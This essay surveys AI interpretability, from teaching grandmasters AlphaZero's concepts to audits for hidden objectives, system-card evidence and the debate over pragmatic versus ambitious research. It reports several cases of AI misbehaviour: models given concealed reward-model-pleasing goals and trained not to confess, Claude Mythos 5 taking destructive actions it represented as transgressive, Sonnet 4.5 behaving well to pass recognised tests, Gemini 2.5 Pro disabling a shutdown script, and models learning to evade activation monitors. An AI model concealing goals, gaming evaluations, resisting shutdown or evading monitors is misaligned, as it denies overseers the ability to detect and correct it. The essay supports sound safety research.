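The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions. They split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, but each phase had only four per concept, so one set could easily have been harder than the other. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas, but they can't rule it out.

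A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before trying the final set. If they had improved just as much, the gain would have come from general practice with AlphaZero's style. The researchers ran this kind of comparison for the student networks, but not for the grandmasters.

### Giving up a queen

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black pushed a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive it away, and AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to e3. The position is the same as if White had moved there directly, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

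That pawn matters several moves later. Black castles, and White's knight captures on d4. A black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to attack from a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

White has given up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White goes on developing pieces. White has the better position because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, but would be losing if that pawn were still on h7.

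Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one line, later gives up a pawn near its own king to open the position. The grandmaster called the plan useful but "not natural". The player scored 0 out of 4 before studying this concept and 2 out of 4 afterwards.

The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. They warn that this description may miss some of the concept's depth, and that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to familiar ones, such as control of space and recapturing pieces, but this only began to explain it. The player's improvement suggests that people can learn a concept from examples before anyone can describe it well.

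### How much of AlphaZero people can learn

The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what is new in a superhuman system, but much weaker evidence about how much they could learn. The researchers chose concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and they looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction. Even after the lessons, the grandmasters missed more than half the puzzles. More time might have helped, since the researchers had to limit the lessons to fit the players' busy schedules.

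AlphaZero as a whole also remains unexplained. Finding a direction that distinguishes good plans from bad ones doesn't explain how earlier layers compute it or how it combines with thousands of others to produce a move. Part of AlphaZero's strength comes from search. A grandmaster can learn to consider an unusual queen sacrifice, but can't examine as many continuations as a computer to see whether it works.

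### Olah's curve

AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are relevant to a conjecture about how easy networks will be to understand as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), after long discussions with Olah. He stresses that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

According to the conjecture, models become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they improve. Very simple models are easy to understand because a few numbers show what they do. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they cannot represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As models approach roughly human ability, their concepts become clearer. Beyond that point, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly foreign to people, so the models get harder to understand again.

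Olah's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier. Cammarata later found the neurons in his improved InceptionV1 much easier to interpret, but Zimmermann and colleagues later found no such benefit from newer or larger vision networks.

AlphaZero's training fits the rising part of the curve better. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether they could predict human chess concepts from the network's activations at different stages of training. Many became predictable around the time its opening play was developing rapidly. They remained predictable after training, when AlphaZero was far stronger than any person. A superhuman network can therefore keep many human concepts while it adds others.

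In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper layers.

This comparison is between layers of one network, whereas Olah's curve is about networks of different ability. A concept may also be harder to detect because the deeper layers encode it in another form, or because the network has already used it and no longer needs it. A better test would measure how well people can learn the concepts in versions of the same program, from beginner to superhuman strength. The evidence so far suggests that unfamiliar concepts appear above human level, but it doesn't show how quickly they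 replace familiar ones or whether people would stop being able to learn them.

Hubinger suspects that the final fall in understanding would occur only if people interpreted networks without help from AI systems. With that help, he thinks understanding might level off or keep improving.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also describes microscope AI, Olah's term for training a network to make predictions and then looking inside it to learn what it has learned, without letting it act in the world. The AlphaZero study is a small example of learning from a network's internals. In mathematics, people have recently been learning from AI systems' outputs instead.

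### Checking a proof without knowing where it came from

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. An internal version of the company's Astra model produced the arguments. One argument settles how large a convex shape can be, in any number of dimensions, if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates.

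The model also wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking, and that it makes no difference who wrote the proof. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unproved step, but according to Quartz (2026), none of the ten proofs contains the word. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem they care about, but they don't have to trust the model's reasoning.

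OpenAI had shown in February why such checks are useful. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts' feedback supported at least five of the attempts, but that one OpenAI had been confident in was wrong.

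A correct answer may reveal very little about how someone found it. You can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, but the multiplication doesn't show whether someone found the factors by trying one divisor after another or by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

A proof usually reveals more than this, because mathematicians can read it and learn why the theorem is true. They can also look for its ideas in earlier work. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The Lean check could not have revealed this history, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its ideas are new. The history doesn't explain how the network came to combine those ideas.

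OpenAI also released a model's narration of its thinking for each solution. This may help mathematicians follow the argument, but it isn't reliable evidence of what happened inside the network. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers didn't match its attribution graph.

None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but it matters more if they want to know what else the model will do. A Lean certificate covers only one proof, and the model's next answer may be advice or a plan that nobody can state as a theorem.

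## Finding a hidden goal with incomplete understanding

A developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone fully understands it. To decide, the developer needs to know whether training has given the model a harmful goal that it conceals. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers planted such a goal in a model and four teams tried to find it.

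### The planted goal

The goal was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models have flaws, so a chatbot can sometimes raise its score in ways that don't help the user. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such flaws. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish.

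They trained a Claude model on invented documents that described these flaws as research findings, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model exploited the others too, although nobody had rewarded it for that. This suggests that it had learned the general goal as well as specific habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the goal when asked.

The four teams knew neither the goal nor how their colleagues had trained the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the goal.

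The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The searches worked well because the data contained the invented documents, but a real hidden goal might arise without any document that spells it out.

Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. But every team that could use an autoencoder on the model could also search the data, so the result doesn't show whether any of them needed the autoencoder. To find out, researchers would need more than four teams, and would have to give some only the weights and others only the data.

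### Fifty-six more hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with invented documents like those in the 2025 experiment. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

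An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with another AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
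| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Amplifying an "honesty" direction in the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model write the user's next message, a method Marks's team had introduced in their audit. They work because a model may have learned to conceal something only when it answers as the assistant, so it may mention it when writing as the user. Without the second AI to write prompts, all three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

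Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little on any type of model. But the agent received only a list of the features that were most active on 50 general prompts, and a model that secretly favours one country may not activate the relevant features until someone mentions foreign policy. A person can also investigate a suspicious feature in ways this agent couldn't. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using an autoencoder than against autoencoders in general. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce good evidence that the agent ignored or failed to interpret.

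How a model learned its behaviour made a large difference. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. The model in the 2025 audit learned about its goal from documents, so it may have been an unusually easy case.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors found the planted bias from outputs alone more often when the organism put that bias into words more readily (a correlation of 0.79). A model that never mentioned its goal would be harder to audit, and that is the kind of model people worry about most.

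### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers also look for problems that nobody planted. They report some of the results in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety tests that they publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with attribution graphs, autoencoder features and activation oracles as practical tools. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

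The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 has an example of what such tools can add. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. According to Anthropic, its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them. A model that deletes files by mistake can produce the same output as one that represents the deletion as forbidden, but the two need different remedies.

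*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A label alone doesn't show that a feature affects behaviour, or in the second case that the model feels guilt. Anthropic's researchers tested for an effect on behaviour by changing the activations, which altered how often the model took destructive actions. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

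Anthropic had used the same approach in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 suddenly showed no harmful behaviour in tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers calculated a direction for this awareness from the difference in activations between contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

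Subtracting a direction can have side effects, so some of that 8 per cent might have come from damage to the model. But the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the 0 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the same kind of awareness in Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

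Another tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, puts activations directly into words. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so researchers can score a description even though nobody knows what the activation represents.

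But a description can score well and still contain false statements. If "the user is asking about Paris, and the model is worried" reconstructs an activation accurately, the mention of Paris may account for all of that accuracy. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the model writing the description can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. Such a description is a useful hypothesis, but researchers still have to test it by changing the activation.

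The final judgement in a system card draws on many kinds of evidence. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 as "very low" because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying properties. Since this estimate relies partly on the comparison, an error in the earlier rating could carry over to the new one.

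*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the confidence of some verdicts in an earlier card. Many of the evaluators were Claude models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Reading a model's written reasoning also misses anything it doesn't write down. The critique praises the card's thoroughness and doesn't claim the model is unsafe.

### Amodei's scan

The long-term aim in Amodei's essay is a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that a jailbreak could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again to check the result.

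He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

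Interpretability has since become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments, but the published evidence falls well short of the 2027 goal. In AuditBench, the best tools didn't use the models' internals, and even they missed the hidden behaviour in more than 40 per cent of runs. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. "Most model problems" is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

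### Nanda's doubts

In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argued against relying on this plan. Nanda had once believed that looking inside models was the only realistic way to make powerful AI reliably safe. His reasoning was that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but should find it much harder to fake its internal processes.

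Nanda accepts the first half of this argument, but objects that it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and then assumes interpretability will meet it. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check the results against. A concept may also overlap with others in the activations. He thinks none of these problems looks easier to solve than those with behavioural tests.

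He also listed ways to strengthen those tests. Researchers can put the same question to many copies of a model and look for inconsistencies, or edit its written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. They can also set traps that might expose a deceptive model. None of these methods is reliable alone, but together they may catch more if they fail for different reasons. He considers interpretability a valuable part of such a combination.

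Nanda's pessimism concerns superintelligence and very high reliability, by which he loosely means a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks earlier systems will be much easier to check, and he makes an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems, because he doesn't feel able to predict its results. He told Wiblin, in an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he didn't expect any other method to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either.

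### Why absence is harder to show

Researchers can show that a model has a hidden goal with just one good piece of evidence that they can check. For example, a team that suspects a model is trying to please reward models can ask the model for recipes and count how often chocolate appears. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is harder, because researchers would have to rule out every goal it might have, including those that affect its behaviour only in situations nobody has tested.

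The auditing experiments tested only whether auditors could find a problem in a model that had one, which is easier than determining whether a model has a problem at all. Amodei writes that the teams had to work out what was wrong with the model, so they knew something was wrong. Every AuditBench model also has a hidden behaviour. Neither experiment could measure how often auditors would report a problem in a model without one, or whether they could correctly conclude that such a model had none.

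When an audit finds no hidden goal in a model, that is evidence that the model has none, and the evidence is stronger if the audit finds a larger share of hidden goals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 58 of them with no false alarms. Of the 942 models in which it finds nothing, 42 still have a hidden goal, so finding nothing lowers the probability of one from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If the audit found 95 of the 100, the probability would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

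Reading most of a model's neurons doesn't solve the problem either. In Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, about 97 per cent of neuron poles had one main job or two related ones. Imagine a model in which researchers can correctly read 97 per cent of the neurons, and a harmful mechanism that uses 20 of them. If each neuron's chance of being readable is independent of the others, the chance that all 20 are readable is

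0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or 54 per cent. To raise this to 99 per cent, researchers would have to read about 99.95 per cent of the neurons. For a mechanism with 200 neurons, reading 97 per cent would give them a chance of only about 0.2 per cent of reading them all.

Finding the mechanism may take much less. If any one of the 20 labels would make researchers suspicious, they would miss the mechanism only if all 20 were unreadable, and the chance of that is 0.03²⁰, which is practically zero. A level of understanding that is too poor to give a complete account of the mechanism can therefore still be excellent for detecting it. But if the labels all look harmless, as in Nanda's example of neurons for socks and pointed objects, reading all 20 might not be enough.

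The assumption of independence may well be wrong. A harmful mechanism might use neurons that are harder to read than average, for example because they are active only in rare situations that the researchers' texts don't include. If researchers can read only 80 per cent of such neurons, the chance of reading all 20 falls to about 1 per cent. Training could make this worse if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects something suspicious in its activations, because the model may learn to do the same thing in a way the monitor can't detect.

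Unreadable neurons might also occur together. In the extreme case, 97 per cent of mechanisms would consist entirely of readable neurons and 3 per cent entirely of unreadable ones. Researchers would have a 97 per cent chance of reading all 20 neurons, up from 54 per cent, but the chance of reading none of them would rise from almost zero to 3 per cent. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, so researchers can't tell how safe a model is from the share of neurons they can read alone.

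### Leaving out what nobody understands

In the discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that researchers who understand 99.9 per cent of a model could run only the part they understand and discard the rest, along with any deception in it.

This would work if the understood part were a separate program that did most of what the model does. One objection was that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they try to explain. Another was that current methods can carry hidden information along, for instance in the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features.

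Mathematical proof could in principle cover everything, but it is very demanding. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the difficulty with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Guaranteeing that an early curve detector will activate a later one requires proving that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers reasonably assume that none does, but a hidden mechanism could escape notice if an assumption like this is wrong.

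*Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* shows that guarantees are possible for very small models. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then used their understanding of the weights to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can also check every one, which is impossible for a chatbot. Proofs also need an exact definition of the behavior, which is available for picking the largest number, but nobody has a mathematical definition of deception that a proof could use.

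### The turn to practical goals

At the end of November 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering after finding progress towards it disappointing. Autoencoders still had large errors, and most methods struggled with models that reason at length and use tools. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that should indicate progress on the real problem. One example it gives is finding the planted goal in Marks's audit.

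The team also recommends trying simple methods first. It investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that this apparent drive for self-preservation was confusion over two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

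Written reasoning can be misleading, as Haiku's account of its own addition showed, but here the researchers tested their explanation by changing the prompt. The result supports a claim only about this behaviour in this setting, and doesn't rule out the model resisting shutdown for another reason.

Simple methods also did well in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts worked better than autoencoder features. The team still recommends autoencoders for open-ended searches, such as looking for a hidden goal. It agrees that some people should keep pursuing full reverse engineering, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical problems.

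### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4, defends the larger goal in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares practical methods to fixing a program by changing its settings until it works. If you don't know why a fix works, you can't tell when it will stop working. He wants knowledge that will still apply to advanced AI, which may be very different from current models.

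Gao also thinks that progress towards full understanding is measurable. The 26 attention heads in the circuit for names in GPT-2 small have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, he says, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI trained the newer models specifically to be easy to interpret. He also admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of. His next target is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

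Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that the field is young and small. It estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time, so slow progress so far is weak evidence about what a larger effort could achieve. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one critic argued that asking for results within ten years steers people away from discoveries like Newton's and Darwin's, whose uses neither man could have predicted. The DeepMind team concedes that this might be true, but replies that many researchers already prefer open-ended work, so a further shift towards practical problems would still help.

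*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* seeks a middle position. It agrees with Nanda's team that research should start from real behaviours and data, but finds both visions incomplete. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal. Nanda's team would count a method that finds most planted goals as a success, while Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for what a model does.

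A reader's objection to Gao's post shows how hard his standard is to meet, even if "full understanding" means only that a person can answer any particular question about the model given enough time. To be certain of even one answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The reader still wanted research like Gao's to continue, because it seemed likely to produce new tools and to remain useful for very different AI systems.
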